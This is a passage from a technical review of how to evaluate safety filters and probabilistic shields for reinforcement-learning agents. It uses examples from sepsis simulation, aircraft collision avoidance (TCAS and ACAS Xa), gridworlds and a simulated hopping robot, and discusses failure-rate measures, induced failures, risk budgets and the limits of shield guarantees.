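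Both minimums are worth computing where possible. If a filter's failure rate is close to the lowest its fallback allows but far above V_min, its developers should improve the fallback, because a better rule for when to intervene would reduce failures very little.

### A policy copied from the optimum

Gross also trained a neural network to treat the simulated patients. The network first learned to copy the optimal policy the model checker had found, and then trained for 25,000 episodes with a shield. Whenever the network proposed a treatment that was not optimal, the shield replaced it with a random choice among the optimal ones. The finished policy achieved the maximum survival probability, 0.8751.

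This is evidence that a network can reproduce an optimal policy from the 47 features, but not that a filter can correct a flawed policy. Unlike most filters, this shield allowed only optimal actions. Gross also gives no result for the same training without the shield, so p_without is unknown and the share removed can't be calculated.

His analysis of how the policy makes decisions is more informative. He shuffled the values of one feature at a time and checked how much the choice of treatment changed. In 93.4% of states, the most important feature was the amount of intravenous fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Deleting this input from the network also reduced survival more than deleting any other. Gross warns that the policy may be continuing a dosing pattern instead of responding to the patient's condition. That could fail in patients whose previous dose poorly reflects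 how ill they are. The death rate alone did not reveal this weakness because it was already as low as the model allows.

The benchmark also cannot show whether a safety filter makes a policy worse at its task. Its only reward is 1 for each patient who survives, so a policy's expected reward equals its survival probability, and any filter that reduces deaths also raises the reward. Testing whether a filter hurts task performance requires a task whose goal is separate from avoiding failure, such as delivering a package without crashing.

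## Comparing failures with and without the filter

Suppose a policy fails in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs without a filter and in 30 of 1,000 with one. Three measures are commonly used to express the improvement. The absolute reduction is the difference between the two failure probabilities, here 3 percentage points. The risk ratio is the failure probability with the filter divided by the failure probability without it, here 0.5. The relative reduction is 1 minus the risk ratio, here 50%. Evaluators can calculate all three even when they cannot compute V_min.

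### When failures are rare

The table compares this filter with one that also halves failures, but in a task where they are a thousand times rarer.

| Measure | Common failure | Rare failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability without the filter | 6% | 0.006% |
| Failure probability with the filter | 3% | 0.003% |
| Absolute reduction | 3 percentage points | 0.003 percentage points |
| Relative reduction | 50% | 50% |
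| Runs for each failure prevented | 33 | 33,000 |

A developer who reported only that the second filter halves deaths would hide how few deaths there were to prevent. That number matters if the filter has side effects. If each filter also caused a different kind of fatal accident in one run out of 10,000, the first would still save many lives, but the second would kill about three people for each one it saved.

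The absolute reduction can make a good filter look useless when failures are rare. Even a filter that prevented all of the rare failures would reduce the failure probability by only 0.006 percentage points. The first filter's reduction is 500 times larger, although that filter leaves half of the failures in place. Evaluators should therefore report the failure probabilities with and without the filter, so that readers can calculate any of these measures.

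The risk ratio is also unstable when there are few failures, as in the comparison of Dyna-SAuR's training failures with those of other methods.

### Prevented and induced failures

The overall rates don't reveal whether the filter causes some failures of its own. To find out, an evaluator can run each episode twice from the same starting state, once without the filter and once with it. The 1,000 pairs might turn out like this:

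| | Fails with the filter | Succeeds with the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails without the filter | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Succeeds without the filter | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The filter prevents 40 failures and induces 10, so 30 failures remain. A filter that prevented 30 and induced none would have the same risk ratio. The difference matters to the people in the 10 induced failures, who would have been fine without the filter. It also matters to the developers, who could remove a third of the remaining failures by stopping the filter from causing them.

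A filter can cause failures if its fallback is bad. A self-driving car that brakes hard as its fallback may be hit from behind on a motorway. Delay can also cause failures, because a correction may be out of date by the time it takes effect. For example, a robot might swerve left to avoid a person who has just stepped left. A wrong model can make the filter replace a safe action with a dangerous one.

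Oscillation between the policy and the filter is a less obvious cause. Suppose the agent beside the lava proposes to cross a slippery tile, with a 10% risk of falling in. The shield rejects this and moves the agent along a path where each step has a 0.5% risk, within its threshold of 1%. If the policy keeps turning back to try the crossing again, the agent may walk up and down beside the lava for a long time. After 100 steps, it has a 39% chance of having fallen in, about four times the risk of the rejected crossing.

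### Aircraft collision avoidance

Aviation has the most experience with this kind of evaluation. Commercial aircraft carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. When a collision seems possible within about 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, it issues an instruction to climb, descend or level off. TCAS resembles a safety filter that corrects the planned flight path, except that the pilot can ignore the correction.

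The usual failure event is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that this definition lets a simulator treat each aircraft as a point instead of modelling its shape. Fewer than one in ten of these events would be collisions.

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, tested TCAS on 500,000 simulated encounters. The encounters came from a statistical model built from nine months of US radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and 393,077 real encounters. Without TCAS, about 0.3% of encounters led to a near-collision. The table gives the results when both aircraft carried version 7.1, as percentages of the near-collisions without TCAS. An "unresolved" near-collision is one that happens both with and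 without TCAS.

| Pilots' behaviour | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow TCAS | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores TCAS | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

If both pilots comply, TCAS removes over 98% of near-collisions, although this lowers the probability of one by only 0.3 percentage points per encounter. If one pilot ignores TCAS, unresolved near-collisions increase about fourfold and induced ones about fourteenfold. TCAS coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, so a pilot who complies can steer into the path of one who doesn't.

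Pilots often don't follow instructions from collision avoidance systems. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) cites an analysis of radar data from around large US airports, in which pilots responded to only 62% of initial instructions to climb or descend. An evaluation that assumed perfect compliance would greatly overstate the system's benefit. An evaluation of a filter that only advises a doctor would have the same problem if it assumed the doctor always followed the advice.

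The risk ratio also depends on the kinds of encounters aircraft have. In a model of European airspace, version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 2.0% when both pilots complied and 20.2% when one didn't. Espindle and colleagues attribute Europe's higher ratios partly to its larger share of aircraft that were climbing or descending, since TCAS is worse at predicting their altitude. But encounters were about seven times as frequent in the US. If both pilots always complied, their figures would imply about 8 remaining near-collisions per 10 million flight hours in the US and about 1.3 in Europe, so the US would have the higher failure rate despite its lower risk ratio.

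ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS, is closer to a shield. Its designers used dynamic programming on a Markov decision process to work out in advance which instruction to give in each situation. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared it with TCAS on simulated European encounters that would have led to 3,835 near-collisions without either system. The risk ratio was about 4.9% for TCAS and between 3.7% and 4.2% for ACAS Xa, depending on what data the other aircraft broadcast.

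EUROCONTROL used acceptance criteria that required the risk ratio to fall by at least 5%. A separate criterion required that induced near-collisions not increase, however many others the new system prevented. Across the whole airspace, ACAS Xa met both. But between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a system, it induced more near-collisions than TCAS and left about the same number unresolved. This breakdown helped the engineers find the cause. In some encounters where one aircraft was climbing or descending after another, ACAS Xa told a pilot to level off in a way that meant crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

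*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) simulated pilots who spot and avoid other aircraft by eye. It says that some induced near-collisions are expected because encounters change quickly, but that a large number suggests the avoidance rules may create a hazard in particular conditions.

Tests can reveal induced failures only if they include episodes that would have gone well without the filter. EUROCONTROL therefore simulated aircraft that would pass at a wide range of vertical distances, many of them safe. In medicine, testing a filter only on simulated patients who die under the original policy would make it look better than it is, because the test would miss every death the filter induced.

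Aviation evaluators also count alerts, because pilots who get too many unnecessary ones may start to ignore them. On recorded radar encounters, ACAS Xa gave 638 instructions and TCAS gave 1,624. But ACAS Xa gave no corrective instruction in 13 of 86 very close encounters, compared with two for TCAS. This result missed another of the acceptance criteria, but aviation working groups accepted it because the simulations showed no substantial effect on collision risk.

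Sometimes no such trade-off is needed. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) tested a system that told pilots to change only their speed. Its risk ratio was 6 to 69 times as high as that of systems that used turns or altitude changes, and it gave three to four times as many alerts.

### Matching the random numbers

Even in aviation, a pair of runs may not show whether the filter prevents a particular failure. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* repeated one encounter with slightly different random sensor errors, while one pilot ignored TCAS. The aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically in one run and 53 feet apart in another. Out of 20 runs, 13 led to a near-collision with TCAS and five with ACAS Xa.

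In patient simulators, chance affects what happens after every treatment. Evaluators often use the same random numbers for the run with the filter and the run without it, a technique called common random numbers. This makes the estimated difference in failures more precise, because good or bad luck tends to affect both runs alike.

The technique can fail once the runs diverge. A simulator normally takes random numbers from a list in order. If the filter's treatment leads to one extra random event, every later event in that run gets a different number from its counterpart in the other run. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) describes this problem in simulated epidemics, where one extra infection changes the numbers that determine later recoveries and contacts. Calculating each number from a label for the event, such as "patient 12, hour 30, change in blood pressure", solves the problem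 because the same event always gets the same number.

A deeper problem remains. When the two runs involve different treatments, there is no single correct way to match their luck. In the invented disease from the previous section, 20% of patients eventually die under the gentle treatment and 15% under the strong one. Suppose a filter always replaces the gentle treatment with the strong one, and a simulator decides each patient's fate with a random number between 0 and 1. Under the gentle treatment, patients die if their number is below 0.20. The simulator could handle the strong treatment in any of these ways:

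| Who dies under the strong treatment | Deaths prevented per 1,000 | Deaths induced per 1,000 | Deaths with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose number is below 0.15 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Patients whose new, separate number is below 0.15 | 170 | 120 | 150 |
| Patients whose number is above 0.85 | 200 | 150 | 150 |

The first row would be right if the strong treatment killed only frail patients who would have died anyway, and the last if it killed only patients who would have recovered on the gentle treatment. The two death rates can't show which row is right, because they are the same in every row.

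*Counterfactual harm* (2022) proves more generally that, when outcomes are uncertain, changing the hidden random factors can change the expected harm to individuals while keeping every treatment's outcome rates the same. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a similar result for learned simulators. Even perfectly calibrated predictions for every action cannot determine what would have happened to the same individual under another action. A simulator can therefore get the overall failure rates with and without the filter exactly right and still give the wrong numbers of prevented and induced failures.

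The overall failure rates limit how many failures the filter could have prevented or induced. With 60 failures without the filter and 30 with it, the filter could have prevented 30 to 60 failures and induced 0 to 30, always preventing 30 more than it induced. The worked example's figures of 40 prevented and 10 induced are one possibility, and they depend on how the simulator matched the runs.

*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) notes that the probability of this kind of harm can be determined exactly only in special cases, but argues that a lower limit can be enough to show that harm occurs. Separate results for different groups of patients can provide such a limit. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients are high-risk, and the filter lowers their failure rate from 10% to 3%. In the other half, it raises the rate from 2% to 3%. Total failures fall from 60 to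 30, but the filter must have induced at least five failures in the second group, however the simulator matches the random numbers.

Evaluators can choose the matching that gives the most precise estimate of the overall difference. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) compared ways to match the randomness when another action replaces a doctor's, and found that matching rules learned for the purpose gave less variable estimates of the treatment effect than fixed rules. If evaluators also report prevented and induced failures, they should state how they matched the runs and preferably show how the counts change under another reasonable method.

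### Choosing what to compare with

So far, we have compared the filtered policy with the same policy unfiltered. Comparing it with something else answers a different question. The table gives invented failure counts for alternatives to the filtered policy, which fails in 30 of 1,000 runs.

| Alternative | Failures | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Same policy without a filter | 60 | Does the filter make this policy safer? |
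| Same policy with a simple rule-based filter | 33 | Is the more complex filter worth the effort? |
| Fallback policy alone | 20 | Is the learned policy worth its extra risk? |
| Policy retrained for safety, without a filter | 28 | Would better training work as well? |
| Current human practice | 45 | Should this system replace what people do now? |

In this example, the filter halves the policy's failures, but a few simple rules would do almost as well. The fallback alone is even safer, so the learned policy is worth using only if it does the task better. It easily could if the fallback is cautious, such as one that always lands a drone. Reporting only the first row would omit the comparisons with the simple rules and the fallback.

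Simple rules can be unsafe, and a later section describes a rule-based filter that made simulated insulin treatment worse. Comparing a complex filter with a simple one is still useful because the simple one is easier to check, so the complex one should have to show a clear advantage.

ACAS Xa reduces near-collisions by about 96% compared with having no collision avoidance system, but by only 16% to 24% compared with TCAS. The second comparison is the relevant one for an airline that already uses TCAS.

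Comparisons with human practice are the hardest to make fairly in a simulator. In the ICU-Sepsis model, clinicians do no better than random treatment, so a filtered policy that beat them there would show little. Real clinicians can also use information that the model leaves out, such as how a patient looks.

### Removing a filter after training

The unfiltered comparison can be unfair if the policy was trained with the filter on. A policy that never experiences the consequences of dangerous actions gets little training signal to avoid them. Switching off the filter then reveals failures that a policy trained without it might have learned to prevent.

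Carr and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks where the agent had only partial information. Their shield masked dangerous actions during training. In some runs, they switched it off suddenly after 1,000 episodes. In others, they gradually lowered the probability that it was active, so the agent could sometimes choose a forbidden action and learn from the penalty. The table gives the average number of safety violations after learning, over 5,000 episodes.

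| Use of the shield | Violations after learning |
|---|---|
| Never used | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 |

An evaluator could credit the shield with preventing 1,023, 502 or 5 violations, depending on which unshielded policy they used for comparison. The figure of 502 is the right one for judging what would happen if the shield suddenly stopped working. But it overstates how much the agent needs a shield, since nearly all of those violations disappeared when the agent had a chance to adjust. In these tasks, policies trained with the shield were also safer than those trained without one, even after the shield was suddenly switched off.

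That benefit isn't guaranteed. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) tested a shield that learns its model of the environment while the policy trains. They trained 30 policies with each method on each of seven tasks and tested every policy for 30 episodes. In a taxi task, 100% of test episodes were safe after training with the shield, compared with 57% after ordinary training. In a task where one robot had to avoid another on a small grid, the shield reduced the average number of unsafe training episodes from 6,996 to 5,623, but the share of safe test episodes fell from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield wrongly treated some useful actions as dangerous, so the policy couldn't learn from them.

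To measure the whole effect of using a filter, evaluators should include a policy that had the same amount of training and a penalty for failures, but no filter at any stage. They can also test the filter-trained policy with its filter off, but should report that result as the effect of losing the filter.

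## Meeting a stated limit on failure probability

A hospital may care less about how many failures a filter prevents than about whether the filtered policy's failure probability stays within an acceptable limit, called the safety threshold ν. The filtered policy meets a threshold of 5% if its failure probability over the stated period is at most 5%, however likely failure was without the filter.

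A filter can meet the limit without preventing any failures. In the ICU-Sepsis model, random treatment has a death rate of 22%, so a filter that never intervened would meet a limit of 25%. A filter that lowered the death rate from 36.7%, the worst in that model, to 26% would miss the same limit despite preventing 107 deaths per 1,000 patients. No filter could meet a limit of 10%, because the lowest achievable death rate is 12.49%. Meeting the limit ν is evidence of a useful filter only if ν lies between V_min and the failure probability without the filter.

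The limit can apply to one policy or to all policies. A developer who will deploy a single fixed policy needs the limit to hold only for that policy. But training and later updates change a policy, so shield designers usually want a guarantee that holds for any policy.

### Checking one action at a time

A common kind of shield compares each action with the safest alternative. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow action a in state s only if

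δ · risk(s, a) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in s

As before, risk(s, a) assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. The shield allows only the safest action when δ is 1, every action when δ is 0, and actions up to twice as risky as the safest one when δ is 0.5.

Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because in some states every action may be dangerous. A fixed threshold could then block every action, whereas the relative rule always allows at least the safest one. In a Pac-Man game and a simulated warehouse, agents with the shield had fewer failures and performed better than agents without it. These results are evidence that the shield reduces failures, but they don't show that it can enforce a limit on the total probability of failure, such as the 0.5% chance of collision that they suggest for a self-driving taxi.

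An example from Heck and colleagues shows why it can't. An agent passes three points in a row. At each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of failure or a longer route with no risk. At the third, it faces a 10% risk whatever it does.

| Shortcuts taken | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 19% |
| Both | 27.1% |

Suppose the limit is 20%, so the agent may take either shortcut but not both. The shield computes a risk of 19% at each shortcut, because it assumes the agent will behave safely afterwards. The safest action has a risk of 10%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both shortcuts, and an agent that takes them fails 27.1% of the time. With δ = 0.6, it blocks both, even for an agent that would take only one.

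An additive version of the rule, which blocks actions that raise the risk by more than a set number of percentage points, has the same problem. Each shortcut adds 9 points, so a shield with a 10-point threshold allows both. If there were 20 such shortcuts in a row, it would allow them all, and the failure probability could reach 89%. To enforce the limit, a shield has to track the risks the agent has already taken.

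### Why even a perfect memory is not enough

Heck and colleagues proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield, even one that remembers the whole episode, can meet the classical standard of making every policy safe and leaving every safe policy unchanged.

Their example has five states: a start, two intermediate states, success and failure. We can picture the intermediate states as rooms. A fair coin sends the agent to the left or the right room, and each room has a safe door and a deadly one. The limit is 0.5. Three policies matter for the proof:

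| Policy | Door in the left room | Door in the right room | Failure probability | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deadly | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| B | Safe | Deadly | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | Deadly | Deadly | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield meets both requirements. Policies A and B are both safe, so the shield must let A take the deadly door in the left room and B take the deadly door in the right room.

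Suppose the agent follows policy C. If the coin sends it left, the shield observes the same history and proposed door as it would under policy A. If the coin sends it right, the shield observes the same history and proposed door as it would under policy B. The shield must respond as it would under those policies, so it allows the deadly door in both cases. Policy C therefore runs unchanged and always fails, which contradicts the assumption that the shield makes every policy safe.

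Choosing the deadly door on the left is acceptable only if the agent would have chosen the safe door on the right. The shield observes only one episode at a time, so it cannot check this.

The same argument works for other limits, such as 0.1. If 80% of episodes end safely before the coin toss, the total failure probability is at most 0.1 exactly when the agent fails in at most half of the remaining episodes. The argument does not work for a limit of zero, because policies A and B are then unsafe and the shield may block both deadly doors. Classical shields can therefore meet both requirements.

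The theorem doesn't apply if the developer can analyse the policy itself. The developer can then compute its failure probability, as Gross did for sepsis treatment, and leave the policy alone if it meets the limit. A shield can also meet both requirements in some environments, such as those where even the most dangerous policy is within the limit.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

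Heck and colleagues describe several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that didn't arise. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken so far:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(reaching step k) · [risk(sₖ, aₖ) − V_min(sₖ)]

The sum covers every step of the episode up to and including the proposed action. The shield allows the action if the sum is at most ν − V_min, where V_min is the value at the start of the episode.

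In the shortcut example, this budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09. The agent reaches the second with probability 0.9, so taking it too would add 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171. This is above the budget, so the shield blocks the second shortcut. An agent that skips the first shortcut may take the second.

The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow unsafe ones. In the room example, each deadly door has an incurred risk of 0.5, exactly the budget, so the shield allows whichever one the agent reaches, and policy C always fails.

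The pessimistic shield treats the agent as if it would have acted as dangerously as possible elsewhere. It allows a risk only after the agent has offset it with safer choices. In the shortcut example, it always blocks the first shortcut, then allows the second because the agent has avoided the first. This shield makes every policy safe, but it interferes with many that were already safe.

A saturated shield also makes every policy safe, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. In the room example, of the two deadly doors, one saturated shield allows only the left and another allows only the right. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing policies that choose each deadly door at most half the time.

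| Shield | Failures under A | Failures under B | Failures under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Optimistic | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Saturated, deadly door allowed on the left | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues give no algorithm that produces one directly. Their program instead approaches one gradually. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes one by one through a record of the choices an agent tried to make. It permits a choice only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters, because choices added early can leave too little of the allowed risk for later, more useful ones.

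The program can work offline, from an existing log, or online, by updating the shield after each episode. The online shield blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and may allow it in later episodes. The shield must wait until the episode ends to update. If it updated immediately in the room example, an agent following policy C could go left and be allowed through the deadly door there. In another run from the same starting shield, the agent could go right and be allowed through the deadly door on that side. Each updated shield would be safe by itself, but the agent would always fail.

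### Tests with three agents and three limits

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in four environments: a slippery corridor with a pit, a small and a large drone delivery task, and a power-management task in which a device serves requests until its battery runs out. In each, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random. They tested each agent with three limits, for a total of 36 combinations. The table shows the failure probability for six of them.

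| Environment and agent | Limit | No shield | Additive local shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 5% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 4.7% |
| Corridor, greedy | 10% | 12.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Corridor, greedy | 20% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Small drone task, random | 5% | 96.2% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Large drone task, random | 5% | about 100% | 10.1% | 4.2% |
| Large drone task, greedy | 20% | 91.2% | 13.9% | 19.7% |

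The additive local shield failed to meet the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations, while the online shield met it in all of them. The local shield often prevented either all failures or none. In the power-management task, it allowed every action the greedy agent chose, so it prevented no failures. In the corridor, it prevented all of the greedy agent's failures at a limit of 10% and none at 20%.

In the small drone task, the local shield prevented about 95% of the random agent's failures but narrowly missed the limit. It would therefore score well on failure reduction but fail a test that only checked the limit. In the corridor with a limit of 20%, the greedy agent was already within the limit, so both shields passed that test without preventing any failures.

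A classical shield achieved zero failures with every agent in all four environments, so the failures that remained under the online shield were avoidable. In the last row, the online shield met its specification, but it let the greedy agent fail almost as often as the limit allowed, and more often than the local shield did. Someone who sets a limit of 20% because it sounds achievable may get a failure rate close to 20% even where far fewer failures are possible.

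The other shields did less well. The multiplicative rule blocked every action with any risk, because any multiple of zero is zero. The pessimistic shield was also about as strict as a classical shield. The optimistic shield barely affected the random agent in the corridor. At a limit of 5%, the agent failed 73.1% of the time with the shield and 73.3% without it.

The figures for the online shield come from three simulation runs of at least 20,000 episodes each, because the shield keeps changing and a model checker can't analyse it as a single object. Its guarantee depends on the proof, which assumes an exact model of the environment. It is unclear how permissive these shields would be in intensive care, where unavoidable deaths may already account for most of the permitted failure probability.

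### Carrying a risk budget through the episode

Another approach makes the remaining risk part of the state. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number to each state, which is the failure probability the agent may still incur from there. It starts at ν. With each action, the policy also chooses the number for every state that could come next, subject to two rules:

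- The average of the new numbers, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the present number.
- No number may be lower than V_min for its state, or a computed upper bound on V_min.

In the shortcut example, the agent's number starts at 0.2. The first shortcut fails with probability 0.1, and a failure state always has the number 1. If the agent takes this shortcut, its number q at the second point must therefore satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q ≤ 0.2, so q is at most 0.111. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the shield blocks it. An agent that skips the first shortcut still has 0.2 and can take the second.

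These rules guarantee the limit. The average number over all episodes starts at ν and never rises. Every failed episode counts as 1 and no episode counts as less than 0, so the share of failed episodes can't exceed ν.

The method avoids the impossibility result because the policy has to divide its budget in advance. In the room example, it does this before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which permits policy A, or the reverse, which permits policy B. It can't assign 1 to both, so policy C is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the values of V_min are exact, the best policy under this shield earns the highest reward of any safe policy. But the policy has to learn how to divide its budget, so an engineer can't simply attach the shield to a finished policy.

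The guarantee also requires the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety. With these, the agents kept their failure probability within limits ranging from 0.1% to 5% throughout training and testing. One environment was a Pac-Man game with more than 100,000 states, even with the coins left out because they don't affect safety.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a simpler scheme that splits the limit into an allowance for each step. With a limit of 5% over 100 steps, an equal split gives 0.05% per step. The shield allows an action only if taking it and then following a fallback policy keeps the chance of failure below that step's allowance. Otherwise, the shield uses the fallback policy's action.

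By their theorem, the total failure probability stays within the limit if the allowances add up to no more than the limit and the fallback's own failure probability is below the limit at the start. But these conditions don't count the fallback's risk towards the total. Suppose the limit is 5% over ten steps, with an allowance of 0.5% each. At the first step, even the fallback has a 4% chance of failing. After that the fallback is perfectly safe, but at each of the other nine steps the policy proposes an action with a risk just under 0.5%. The shield allows them all, and the total failure probability is about 8.2%.

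The scheme can guarantee a total failure probability no greater than the fallback's initial risk plus the sum of the allowances. That initial risk hardly matters if the fallback almost never fails, but it would matter a great deal in the ICU-Sepsis model, where many patients die even under the safest policy.

Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a running budget, which subtracts the immediate risk at each step and divides the remainder by the probability of surviving that step. In the example above, the dangerous first step would leave (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 1%, for the other nine steps. The running budget accounts for the fallback's risk and is less cautious than an equal split when the early steps are safe.

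Their guarantees depend on what the shield knows about the environment:

| Knowledge | Guarantee, if the fallback's risk fits within the budget |
|---|---|
| Exact transition probabilities | The limit holds from the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | The limit holds with a stated confidence, after enough observations of every action in every state |
| Learned risk estimates without a model | The limit holds once the estimates have converged |

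The number of observations in the second row grows with (H/ε′)², where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and ε′ is the tolerated error, which must be smaller than the allowance per step. For 100 steps and an error of 0.05%, this factor alone is 40 billion, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest for rare failures. All three rows also assume that the shield looks far enough ahead to detect every action that is too dangerous.

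When Goodall and Belardinelli compared the two budget methods with exact models, each fell slightly short of its target in one environment. RECREG had a safety probability of 0.951 against a target of 0.96, and the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had 0.985 against 0.99. Both shortfalls were within the reported margin of error, so they are weak evidence of a real violation.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends budgets to environments without a known model. A neural network, called a critic, estimates the future cost of each action. The method guarantees that expected discounted cost exceeds the budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where Δ is the critic's largest error and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the excess can be as large as 2. That may be tolerable for a cost budget of 10, but it would make a limit on failure probability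 meaningless, because a probability cannot exceed 1. On six simulated robot tasks, the method mostly stayed within its cost budget, with occasional small violations.

### Shields built from uncertain data

For patients, nobody knows the exact transition probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore replaces each estimated probability with an interval. If an action occurs N times in the data, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

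η = √(ln(2/δ_T) / (2N))

Here δ_T is the permitted chance that this particular interval misses the true value. To be 95% confident that every interval is right, the method divides the remaining 5% among all the transitions in the model. With 1,000 transitions, δ_T is 0.00005, and the margins are:

| Times the action occurs in the data | Margin on each side |
|---|---|
| 20 | 51 percentage points |
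| 100 | 23 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 2.3 percentage points |

The widest of these intervals would give almost no information about the risk of the rarest treatments in the ICU-Sepsis model, which doctors gave just over 20 times in a state. The formula is deliberately simple, and other statistical methods can give narrower intervals.

The shield then computes each action's risk under the worst probabilities within the intervals. The method requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. The data must also come from the environment where the agent will act. A shield built from one hospital's records is not guaranteed to meet the failure limit at another hospital with different patients.

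The confidence level and the failure limit are separate. A shield with 95% confidence and a limit of 1% does not guarantee that 99% of patients will be safe, because there is up to a 5% chance that the intervals are wrong, and then the failure probability could be anything.

Even if the intervals are right, this shield limits only the risk from the present state onwards. To keep the computation manageable, it leaves out the risks the agent took earlier, so it would have the same trouble with the two shortcuts as the local shields. It guarantees that a sufficiently safe way to continue exists after each permitted action, which is weaker than a limit on the failure probability of the whole episode.

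In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update such a shield while the agent learns. Suppose the data show that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. This is safer, but the agent may never collect the data that would show the action is acceptable. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows the action, so the agent learns more but may fail more often. Trying the action on patients to learn its risk would be hard to justify in treatment decisions.

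This shield is also memoryless. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may reach a state where no action meets the threshold. The shield then allows only actions close to the safest one. An evaluator should record how often this happens, because the threshold doesn't hold in those states.

### A 99% target missed in practice

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The robot had to move forward six metres without falling while random disturbances changed its velocity. Its main policy had trained without disturbances and learned to move fast. The fallback policy had trained with disturbances and put less weight on speed.

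A neural network estimated the probability that the robot would succeed under the fallback policy. At each step, the filter simulated 100 possible next states and averaged the network's estimates for them. If the average was below 99%, the fallback took over. The robot started from a state where the estimate was above 99%.

Fontanari and colleagues ran 100 trials with the filter and 100 without it, using the same disturbances for both, and repeated this with 11 random seeds. The noise level in the table is the largest possible disturbance, in metres per second. The network was trained at a noise level of 0.15.

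| Noise level | Success without the filter | Success with the filter | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1% | 99.1% | 69% |
| 0.15 | 90.8% | 97.2% | 70% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 91.0% | 47% |

The filter reduced failures at every noise level, but it reached a 99% success rate only at the lowest. At the level used in training, the robot fell in 2.8% of trials, nearly three times the intended 1%. Results at that level also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.2 successes per 100 trials. Chance alone would produce about 1.7 if every seed had the same success rate, so some seeds must have done considerably worse than average.

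Fontanari and colleagues believe the cause was a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the robot visited in the test. The network learned from runs of the fallback policy, but the faster main policy could take the robot into positions that were rare in those runs, where the estimates may have been too high. Their explanation is plausible, and such mismatches are a general problem for filters with learned risk estimates, because the policy a filter is supposed to correct often behaves differently from the one that produced the data.

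The filter's rule may also have contributed. It applied the 99% threshold separately at each step and kept no record of earlier risks, so even perfect estimates would not have guaranteed 99% success over the whole six metres. To tell the two causes apart, the researchers could start many runs of the fallback policy from states that the main policy visited. If the robot succeeded less often than the network predicted, the estimates were at fault. If the predictions were accurate, the filter would need a risk budget for the whole episode.

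## Whether the task still gets done

When standing still is safe, a filter can prevent every avoidable failure by stopping the agent from acting, for example by keeping a drone on the ground. An evaluator therefore also has to check that the agent still does its task.

Carr and colleagues found a milder case. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to reach a goal without running out of fuel, and its moves have uncertain effects. The shield sends the agent back to refuel just before it strays too far from a station, so it may need several attempts. In short episodes the shielded agent never reached the goal, while an unshielded agent risked running out of fuel and often got there in under 13 steps. The difference faded as episodes got longer, so evaluators should measure performance under the time limit that will apply in real use.

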